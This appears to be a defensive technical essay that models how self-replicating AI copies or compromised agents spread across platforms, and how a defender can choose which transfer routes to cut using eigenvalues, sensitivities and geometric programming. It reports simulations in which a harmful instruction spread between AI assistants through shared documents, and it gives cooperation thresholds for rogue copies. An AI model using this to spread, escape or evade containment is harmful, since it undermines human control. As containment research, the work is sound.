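In Chicago, re-ranking led to fewer than half as many infections as a single ranking. In Miami, it led to about 80% fewer infections than the best alternative, while in Washington it made no difference. The New York result varied by about 88,000 infections between simulations, which is more than its advantage over the single ranking. Li and colleagues also tried 50 combinations of settings for each result, which may have helped their method more than simpler methods that have no settings to tune.

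Most of the gain came from choosing where to cut rather than from re-ranking. An equal 5% cut to all links barely changed the outcome in Chicago, while the same budget used on the highest-scoring links prevented about four fifths of infections. A matrix of AI platforms would probably have far fewer links, and it's unclear whether its weight would be as unevenly distributed.

### Singular values are not eigenvalues

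Li and colleagues minimize singular values rather than eigenvalues. The largest singular value, σ, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the size of a population, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers on each platform. The stable distribution grows by a factor of λ in one step, so σ can't be smaller than λ. Bringing σ below 1 therefore guarantees that λ is below 1.

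The guarantee can require more containment than necessary, because σ also counts growth that can't continue. For example, if the only route in a matrix is a one-way link of rate 2, one copy starts two more in the next step, so σ is 2. Those two copies start no others, so λ is 0.

In the example of networked and isolated agents, σ and λ are close, at 1.103 and 1.092. If each networked agent also compromises two agents of a third type that never compromise others, σ rises above 2 while λ stays at 1.092. Suppose the defender can cut rates by a total of 0.15. To minimize σ, the defender would make the entire cut on the new one-way route, which leaves λ unchanged. Making the cut on N-to-S instead would bring λ to 1.

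This problem hardly affects the eight city networks. Li and colleagues built each one by multiplying a table of movements by its own transpose, which gives a symmetric matrix whose singular values equal its eigenvalues. A transfer matrix for AI copies would probably contain many one-way or uneven routes, so a defender should rank cuts by v_i w_j and check λ itself.

Despite this drawback, Li and colleagues' objective has the advantage of being convex, so any plan that small changes can't improve is the best possible. Their algorithm approaches that plan with an error inversely proportional to the number of rounds. Choosing, for each network, how many of the largest singular values to minimize improved results by an average of 40.2% over minimizing only the largest.

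### When most platforms already have copies

λ describes growth while there is still plenty of room to spread. In a large outbreak, some transfers go to machines that already run copies, so the original ranking may give too much weight to routes that no longer matter.

*Effective approach to epidemic containment using link equations in complex networks* (Matamalas, Arenas and Gómez, 2018) scores links for an established epidemic instead. A link scores highly if it often joins an infected person to a healthy one, and if the healthy person has many other healthy neighbours to infect. The scores are recalculated after each removal. In simulations, this method often stopped epidemics with fewer removals than the eigenvector score, and it kept more of the network connected. For AI copies, keeping more of the network connected could mean less disruption to legitimate traffic.

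They also tested a method that removes the links lying on the largest number of shortest paths through the network. It did well at first because it separated the network's modules, but each module could then sustain its own epidemic. Similarly, if a defender isolates a supercritical niche without cutting anything inside it, copies can keep spreading there.

### Why choosing whole routes is hard

No practical method is known that always finds the best set of links or nodes to remove from a large network. *Spectral Methods for Immunization of Large Networks* (Ahmad, Shabbir and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that the problem is hard for nodes. In a network where links run both ways, λ is zero only if no links remain. Deciding whether removing k nodes can bring λ to zero therefore means deciding whether some set of k nodes touches every link. This is the vertex cover problem, which is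 NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case without its running time growing explosively as networks get larger.

Saha, Adiga and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius To Control Epidemic Spread*, report that choosing links is just as hard. They also prove that, on some specially built networks, removing links in order of their eigenvector scores takes out many times more links than necessary, by a factor that grows with the size of the network.

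Their own algorithm repeatedly removes the link that breaks the most closed walks per unit of cost. A closed walk is a sequence of links that returns to its starting point. If each closed walk counts once for every node it could start from, the number of closed walks of length k equals the sum of the kth powers of the eigenvalues. For large even k, the dominant eigenvalue largely determines that sum.

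Saha and colleagues prove that this brings λ to within a chosen margin of the target. The cost is at most the lowest possible cost multiplied by a constant, log n and log Δ, where n is the number of nodes and Δ is the largest number of links at any node. A slower version eliminates the log Δ factor. On real and simulated networks, the algorithm left λ at least 10–20% lower than simpler rankings did for the same number of removals.

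The guarantee applies only to networks in which every link runs equally in both directions, so it doesn't cover most transfer matrices. It also allows λ to finish slightly above the target. With a margin of 10%, for example, the defender would have to aim for 0.90 to be sure of reaching 0.99.

Ahmad and colleagues use closed walks to choose which nodes to remove. They prove that a node breaks fewer new walks if others have already been removed, so choosing nodes greedily breaks at least 63% as many walks as the best set of the same size.

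They claim the same 63% guarantee for a greedy choice based directly on λ, but a simple example contradicts this. In a network of three separate pairs of linked nodes, λ is 1, and removing one node from each pair lowers it to 0. As in the niche problem, no single removal lowers λ, so a greedy method has to pick its first nodes arbitrarily. If it removes both nodes of one pair, its third removal can break only one of the other two pairs, and λ stays at 1.

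### Gradual cuts and geometric programming

The problem becomes much easier if the defender can lower rates gradually and each further reduction costs more. Lewis and colleagues give an example for scentless chamomile, an invasive weed. One control divides seed production by τ, the other divides plant growth by σ (here a control setting, not a singular value), and the costs are τ − 1 and σ − 1. With simplified numbers, the population stops growing when

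τ = 1 + 1/σ + 1/σ²

Controlling only seeds requires τ = 3, at a cost of 2. Controlling only growth never works, because containment requires τ above 1, which means controlling seeds too. The combination with the lowest cost, 1.60, is τ = 2.08 and σ = 1.52.

Geometric programming solves problems of this form with any number of controls. It handles sums of terms in which positive numbers multiply powers of the unknowns. If r_ij is the fraction of the rate a_ij that remains, λ is at most 1 exactly when there are positive numbers u_i such that, for every platform i,

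Σ_j a_ij r_ij u_j / u_i ≤ 1

We can check this by multiplying both sides by u_i, which gives Au ≤ u for the reduced matrix. Multiplying by its left eigenvector v then gives λvᵀu ≤ vᵀu, so λ can't exceed 1. Conversely, if λ is at most 1, we can take u to be the stable distribution w.

Every term in the constraint has the required form. Replacing the unknowns with their logarithms makes the constraint convex, for the same reason that log λ is convex in the logarithms of the rates. If the total cost also has the required form, standard software can find a plan that is guaranteed to have the lowest possible total cost.

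Suppose, for the networked and isolated agents, that leaving a fraction r of a rate costs c(1/r − 1). Halving the rate costs c and cutting it to a tenth costs 9c. Let c be 3 for N-to-N, 1 for each crossing route and 2 for S-to-S. The next table compares plans that bring λ to 1:

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cut N-to-N by 20% | 0.75 |
| Cut N-to-S by 37.5% | 0.60 |
| Cut both crossing routes by 20.9% | 0.53 |
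| Cut N-to-N by 3.7% and both crossing routes by 16.6% | 0.52 |

The last plan takes the least possible effort. It spreads the work over three routes because the first few percent of each cut take little effort. If effort were proportional to the rate removed, and the two crossing routes were equally hard to cut, cutting N-to-S alone would take less effort than cutting both.

Whether to concentrate or spread the effort can therefore depend on how costs rise with the size of a cut, so a defender should estimate this before choosing a method. Costs proportional to the amount removed don't fit geometric programming, because they contain a negative term. The method also can't represent closing a route completely, because zero has no logarithm. A defender who can close routes has to test those closures separately and use geometric programming for the remaining gradual cuts.

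### A planning procedure

A planner with a complete matrix can combine these methods as follows:

1. List the available controls. For each, record which rates it changes, how far it can lower them and what it costs. Note any control that blocks moves, because it may raise some rates.
2. Apply all the controls that lower rates at full strength and calculate λ. If it is still 1 or more, look for a control that acts inside the group that keeps growing.
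3. Calculate T for each control that scales a fixed set of rates. This shows whether the control could stop growth alone and how strong it would have to be.
4. If there are few enough packages, calculate λ for all of them and keep the cheapest with a λ below 1.
5. If there are too many, use small cuts with repeated re-ranking, starting from several different initial closures. For gradual cuts with suitable costs, use geometric programming instead.
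6. Undo each cut in the resulting plan, one at a time, and recalculate λ. Drop any cut that the plan doesn't need, beginning with the most expensive.
7. Calculate λ for the whole matrix and for each niche after the cuts. Choose a plan that leaves λ some way below 1, since a plan that only just reaches the threshold has no room for error in the rates.

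## Testing the plan against uncertain rates, diverted copies and limited outbreaks

A plan that brings the calculated λ below 1 may not do so in practice, because most of the rates in the matrix would be rough estimates for AI copies. Copies that meet a blocked route may also switch to another, and an outbreak that is certain to die out can still do a lot of damage first. A defender can test a plan against each of these problems before relying on it.

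### How often each route comes first

The defender can draw many plausible matrices, rank the routes in each, and count how often each route comes first. In the example of networked agents (N) and isolated agents (S), the rates are 0.75 for N-to-N, 0.40 for N-to-S, 0.55 for S-to-N and 0.45 for S-to-S. With these rates, λ is 1.092 per generation and N-to-N has the highest sensitivity.

N-to-S has the same source, so it overtakes N-to-N when an isolated agent has a higher reproductive value than a networked one. With two classes, this happens exactly when isolated agents compromise more agents in total. At present, the totals are 1.15 for a networked agent and 1.00 for an isolated one. To see why the totals decide it, divide the first column of vᵀA = λvᵀ by v_N, which gives

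0.75 + 0.40 × v_S/v_N = λ

If v_S were larger than v_N, the networked total would have to be less than λ and, by the same argument, the isolated total more than λ.

Suppose that the four errors are independent and that every value within the stated range is equally likely. Each route then has the highest sensitivity in the following share of matrices:

| Route | Each rate within 20% of its estimate | Each rate within 50% of its estimate |
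|---|---|---|
| N to N | 87.2% | 62.6% |
| N to S | 12.8% | 29.0% |
| S to N | 0% | 4.6% |
| S to S | 0% | 3.8% |

These shares could be calculated exactly because there are only two classes. With more platforms, a computer would draw several thousand matrices at random.

The errors may not be independent. If networked agents stay compromised for less time than the defender thinks, the estimates of both rates leaving N are too high by the same fraction. N-to-S comes first if the actual time is more than 13% shorter than estimated, even if every other estimate is correct.

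An error of 50% isn't extreme, given that adoption rates in the tests by Wu and colleagues ranged from 40% to 95%. Default settings can also determine whether a route exists. One tool's runs shared a network, but a second tool, Harbor, gave each run its own, and a direct read between runs failed. A defender who doesn't know which settings are in use should include matrices with the route open and with it closed.

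### The dispute over elasticity rankings

Ecologists have argued about how far to trust elasticity rankings. In *Reliability of Conservation Actions Based on Elasticity Analysis of Matrix Models*, Mills, Doak and Wisdom (1999) examined whether managers use elasticity in ways that conflict with its mathematics, using one hypothetical example and data on prairie chickens, desert tortoises and killer whales. They found that a change in one rate could reorder the elasticities, and that forecasts from an average matrix could mislead when rates changed by different amounts.

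Ehrlén and colleagues published a comment on the paper. In *Elasticity Analysis for Conservation Decision Making*, Mills, Doak and Wisdom (2001) welcomed the comment and said they completely agreed with part of it. The formula is not in doubt, so the disagreement seems to have been about how to use elasticities in practice.

The same researchers had by then proposed a way to include the uncertainty, called life-stage simulation analysis (Wisdom, Mills and Doak, 2000, *Life stage simulation analysis*). The user specifies how uncertain each rate is, how much it varies and which rates vary together. A computer then draws many matrices and estimates how strongly each rate affects λ. For prairie chickens under a hypothetical conservation plan, Wisdom and colleagues found that managers could reach the desired growth by changing any of several rates. They recommend the method as a complement to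 elasticity analysis.

Later fieldwork supports the criticism. *The relative importance of reproduction and survival* reports that in two dolphin populations, reproduction mattered much more than elasticities suggested when each rate varied over its observed range. Elasticities don't account for differences in how much rates vary, such as 5% for one and 50% for another.

It also helps to report the most that each rate could change λ. For the endangered Ohlone tiger beetle, *The Implications of Habitat Management on the Population Viability* gives elasticities with confidence intervals, some very wide, and the highest λ that each rate could produce. At one of the five sites, λ stayed below 1 even with egg survival at its maximum. For containment, the equivalent figure is the lowest λ that a control can achieve.

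### Which rates to measure better

Uncertainty about a rate matters to the defender only if a better estimate could change the plan. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* compares elasticity with the expected value of perfect information, the average improvement in a decision from knowing a rate exactly. In its wildlife harvest model, this improvement was zero for some rates because no plausible value of those rates would have changed the harvest decision.

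The same thing happens with the invented effort figures for the N and S example. In those figures, the same cut takes three times as much effort on N-to-N as on either crossing route, and twice as much on S-to-S. If every rate is within 20% of its estimate, a crossing route always gives the largest fall in λ per unit of effort. N-to-S ranks first whenever its rate is below S-to-N's, as it is in 98% of the matrices. With errors of up to 50%, N-to-S ranks first in about three quarters of the matrices.

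Better estimates of N-to-N and S-to-S would not change where to make the first cut, even though N-to-N has the largest elasticity in the matrix. They would help determine how large the cuts need to be.

### How much margin to leave

A plan that brings the estimated λ to exactly 1 would fail in roughly half of the plausible matrices. To be certain that a plan works for every matrix in the range, the defender only needs to calculate λ with every rate at its upper limit. This is the worst case because raising any rate raises λ.

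With the estimated rates, cutting N-to-S by 37.5% stops the growth. If every rate is 20% higher, the product of the crossing rates is 0.317 and has to fall to 0.046, which takes an 85% cut in N-to-S. If every rate is a third higher, the N-to-N rate reaches 1, and no cut in N-to-S can bring λ below 1.

Planning for the worst case on every route at once may be too cautious, because all the errors would have to be in the same direction. The defender could instead choose a plan that works in, say, 95% of the random matrices, and prepare a control on N-to-N in case growth continues.

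### Copies that switch to another route

All the calculations so far assume that a copy whose transfer is blocked isn't diverted elsewhere. Kerr and colleagues note that their use of elasticity for invasive plants relies on a similar assumption, that lowering some rates doesn't raise others. They recommend experiments that measure both the good and bad effects of a control on each rate.

Suppose the defender blocks a fifth of N-to-N transfers, which lowers that rate from 0.75 to 0.60 and should bring λ to 1. If half of the blocked transfers go to isolated agents instead, the N-to-S rate rises from 0.40 to 0.475 and λ is 1.042, so the plan loses nearly half its effect.

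The defender could still stop the growth by cutting N-to-N by 40% instead of 20%. But if every blocked transfer reached an isolated agent, each networked agent would still compromise 1.15 others, and even closing N-to-N completely would leave λ at 1.05.

For a small block, the sensitivities show whether diversion could make things worse. If a fraction f of the transfers blocked on the route from j to i go to platform k instead, then blocking ε transfers per copy on j changes λ by

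Δλ = −ε (v_i − f v_k) w_j / Σ v_m w_m

The block backfires when f is larger than v_i/v_k. That limit is 86% if blocked N-to-S transfers switch to networked agents. It is 117% if blocked N-to-N transfers switch to isolated agents, so in that case a small block could backfire only if each blocked transfer led to more than one elsewhere. A defender with no data on diversion can calculate λ for several values of f, including 1.

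### The expected size of an outbreak that dies out

Once λ is below 1, every outbreak ends in the model, and a lower λ may no longer be the best aim. The defender may care more about how many copies there will be in total. If x lists the starting copies on each platform, the expected numbers in later generations are Ax, A²x and so on. Adding them all up gives

expected total = 1ᵀ(I + A + A² + …)x = 1ᵀ(I − A)⁻¹x

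where 1ᵀ is a row of ones that adds up the platforms. Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo (2026), in *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes*, use the same formula for chains of events such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a generation matrix, it counts every copy once, including the first. In a weekly matrix, it counts a copy again for each week it survives, so the result is in copy-weeks.

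The expected total can be large even when the calculated λ is below 1. Cutting N-to-S by 40% brings λ to 0.993, but one compromised networked agent still leads to an expected total of 144. A 50% cut brings λ to 0.964 and the expected total to 27.

To find how each rate affects the total, write G for (I − A)⁻¹. If the matrix changes by ΔA, the new inverse G′ satisfies

G′ − G = G′ ΔA G

Multiplying both sides by (I − A − ΔA) from the left and (I − A) from the right confirms this, because each side becomes ΔA. For a small change, G′ is close to G, so the total changes by 1ᵀGΔAGx. If only a_ij changes, the sensitivity of the total is

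(1ᵀG)_i × (Gx)_j

The first factor is the expected total from one copy on the destination platform. The second is the expected number of copies that ever run on the source platform. They correspond to v_i and w_j in the sensitivity of λ, but they depend on where the outbreak starts and account for its early stages.

In a constructed example, controls have lowered N-to-N to 0.60, S-to-S to 0.30 and both crossing rates to 0.05. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.608, and an outbreak from one isolated agent has an expected total of 1.62.

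| Route | Sensitivity of λ | Sensitivity of the total, starting on S |
|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.974 | 0.49 |
| N to S | 0.158 | 0.29 |
| S to N | 0.158 | 3.90 |
| S to S | 0.026 | 2.34 |

N-to-N ranks first for λ because almost all the copies in a long-lived outbreak would be networked. For an outbreak that starts on an isolated agent, S-to-N has eight times as much effect on the total as N-to-N, because most such outbreaks end before they reach a networked agent. If the outbreak started on a networked agent, N-to-N would rank first for both λ and the total, with a sensitivity of 6.82 for the total. A defender who doesn't know where an outbreak will start can set x to the probabilities of it starting on each platform.

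Equal percentage cuts give a different ranking. For an outbreak that starts on S, a 1% cut to S-to-S lowers the expected total by 0.43%, compared with 0.18% for the same cut to N-to-N and 0.12% for S-to-N.

The total also shows how large the problem stays if new outbreaks keep starting. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that its matrix covers only spread between agents, so a compromised release that reaches many agents at once counts as an outside event. If an outside event newly compromises one isolated agent in every generation, the constructed example settles at an average of 1.62 compromised agents per generation. The compromise never dies out, even though λ stays at 0.608.

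A defender may also want to know how long to wait before treating an outbreak as over. *EVOMAL* (2026), which studies harmful skills that coding agents write and reuse, restates a limit for outbreaks with one type of copy. The chance that any copies remain after t generations is at most the starting number times λ^t. With ten starting copies and a λ of 0.9, that chance is at most about 5% after 50 generations.

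### When a few copies do most of the spreading

Each matrix entry is an average, and very different patterns of spread can have the same average. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how a harmful instruction spread in simulated groups of people who each had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants could pass the instruction on only through documents their users shared. As in the other experiments on running agents, no model weights were copied.

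In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, 318 assistants became infected. Of these, 53% infected no other assistant, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Late infection only partly explains why so many infected none, because 43% of the assistants infected about 20 or more steps before the end of a run also infected none.

The unevenness varied by AI model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, while one assistant running Kimi-K2.6 infected 19. These estimates are rough because there were only three runs per model and the researchers inferred who infected whom from the order in which assistants read documents.

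Uneven spread makes it more likely that an outbreak dies out early. According to the standard theorem that *EVOMAL* restates, the chance η that an outbreak from one copy dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

η = p₀ + p₁η + p₂η² + …

where p_k is the chance that a copy leaves k successors. The whole distribution appears in the equation, and λ is only its average. In the simulated groups, each assistant infected in the first 15 steps infected 1.66 others on average. If spread at that rate followed a Poisson distribution, an outbreak from one assistant would take off 67% of the time. With the uneven distribution that the researchers fitted to all the runs, it would take off only 36% of the time. Uneven spread therefore makes it even harder to judge λ from outbreaks that disappear.

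The averages also hide differences between copies, which a defender could use by targeting the most active ones. Suppose that 10% of copies leave ten successors each and the other 90% leave an average of 0.5, so that λ is 1.45. Stopping a random tenth of copies from spreading lowers λ to about 1.31, while stopping the most active tenth lowers it to 0.45. Targeting requires the defender to identify those copies in advance. In the simulations, the three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run, so screening widely shared documents first could prevent much of the spread.

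If the differences are predictable, the active copies should count as a separate platform in the matrix, because new copies may be more likely to land among them. If a quarter of new copies landed there instead of a tenth, λ in the example would be 2.88. The simulations showed little sign of this over a whole run. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others became infected.

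Averages per assistant also leave out anything that can restart the spread later. One document infected 14 assistants over 41 steps, long after its author had finished with it. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. Clearing an assistant's memory didn't remove the documents, which could infect it again, so the matrix needs a separate class for infected documents. For AI copies, stored model weights that remain after a shutdown might also need their own class.

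### Temporary growth before decline

The expected number of copies can rise for several generations even when λ is below 1. The effect is strongest when copies pass one way through a series of platforms. In a constructed example, each copy on a cloud account leaves 0.8 copies on cloud accounts and 2 on company servers, and each server copy leaves 0.8 on servers and none on cloud accounts. The dominant eigenvalue λ is 0.8. From one cloud copy, the expected number rises to 2.8, 3.8, 4.4 and 4.5 over the next four generations, then falls. The expected total across all generations, including the first copy, is 55.

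Most of that total comes from the one-way route. Without it, a cloud copy and its successors would number 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Those five send 10 copies to servers, and each of the 10 grows to five, counting itself, which adds 50. A third platform with the same rates, supplied by the servers, would add 500 more. Sornette and colleagues give the general rule for such chains, which is to multiply the rates of the one-way links, then divide by 1 − λ for each platform or group on the path, using its own λ.

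A defender following the original ranking would leave one-way links open, because they don't affect λ. But closing the link in the two-platform example lowers the expected total from 55 to 5.

One-way chains also make very large outbreaks more common when several groups are near the threshold. Sornette and colleagues show that, for one group with a λ of exactly 1 and moderate random variation, the chance of an outbreak larger than s falls in proportion to 1/√s, so an outbreak a hundred times as large is a tenth as likely. If that group feeds a second one that is also at the threshold, the chance falls only as s^(−1/4), and an outbreak a hundred times as large is about a third as likely. This happens because the first group's total becomes the second group's number of starting copies, so an unusually large outbreak in the first can be multiplied by unusually high growth in the second. This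 is another reason to bring each group's λ well below 1.

### When platforms fill up

An outbreak can also slow down because it runs out of new targets. In the simulated groups of assistants, those infected in the first 15 steps infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the AI model. Those infected in the next 15 steps infected only 0.4 to 0.9, because fewer uninfected assistants remained. This drop happened without any defence, so a defender who had started a control at step 15 might have wrongly attributed the drop to it.

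If crowding slows every route by the same fraction, and that fraction depends only on the total number of copies, the original ranking still holds. The population levels off when crowding has reduced λ to 1, so a lower initial λ means a lower final level. Suppose the fraction of attempts that can still succeed is 1 − n/1,000, where n is the number of compromised agents. The N and S example then levels off at 85 agents. Cutting the N-to-S route by 10% lowers the initial λ by 2% and the final level by 23%, to 65.

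The ranking can change completely if one platform fills up first. Suppose there is room for only 1,000 compromised networked agents per generation but plenty of room for isolated ones. The population settles at 1,000 networked agents and 727 isolated ones. Cutting N-to-N by 10% changes neither number, because there are still more than enough attempts to fill every networked place. Cutting N-to-S by 10% lowers the number of isolated agents to 655. Cutting N-to-N would have no lasting effect until the cut passed 20%, where λ reaches 1 and the population can no longer sustain itself.

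For more complicated crowding effects, *Perturbation analysis of nonlinear matrix population models* (Caswell, 2008) derives a general formula for how the settled population responds to any change in the rates. The formula includes both the direct effect of the change and the further changes in the rates as the population adjusts. In the paper's example of an insect-like species whose juveniles survive less often as the population grows, higher fertility slightly lowers the number of adults, so a small cut in fertility would slightly increase it.

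### When larger populations spread faster

Cooperation between copies would have the opposite effect from crowding. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, all N copies work together on each attempt to add more. Every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β), where β measures how much cooperation helps.

Their threshold of about 463 copies assumes that 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, that growth requires a 20% success rate, and that β is 0.035, so each doubling of the number of copies removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is about 86 when β is 0.07 and about 5,800 when β is 0.02. A small error in β, which is already hard to measure, can therefore move the threshold by a factor of more than ten.

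Crawley and Tanaka suggest gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and measuring how their success rates change. A defender could use these measurements to build a separate matrix for each population size and calculate its λ.

When copies cooperate, the defender can also stop growth by shutting down enough of them once. If the population grows only above 463 copies, shutting down 150 out of 600 leaves 450, which is too few for growth even though no route has been blocked. In a model with fixed rates, the same shutdown wouldn't change λ, so the survivors would grow as fast as before. The cooperation model assumes that the fraction lost per step is the same at every population size. If larger populations are easier to detect, the threshold could be higher or might not exist.

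### Controls that take turns

A defender with limited staff might guard one route this week and another the next. Two measures that would each stop an outbreak if used continuously can fail when the defender alternates between them, as in Cadotte's example of alternating rules.

Suppose copies run on two platforms, cloud accounts and company servers. Each week, every copy leaves 0.3 copies on its own platform and sends 1.5 to the other if the route there is unguarded, or 0.1 if it is guarded. The defender guards the route into servers in odd weeks and the route into cloud accounts in even weeks.

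If either arrangement stayed in place, λ would be 0.3 + √(1.5 × 0.1) = 0.69, and the outbreak would die out. But a server copy that spreads to cloud accounts in an odd week finds the way back to servers open in the even week. To calculate the growth over both weeks, we multiply the two matrices, with the first week's on the right:

| | from cloud accounts | from company servers |
|---|---|---|
| to cloud accounts | 0.10 | 0.48 |
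| to company servers | 0.48 | 2.34 |

The dominant eigenvalue of this product is 2.44, so the population grows by an average of 56% a week. Averaging the two weekly matrices gives a λ of only 1.10, which badly underestimates the growth. The defender would do better to choose either route and guard it every week.
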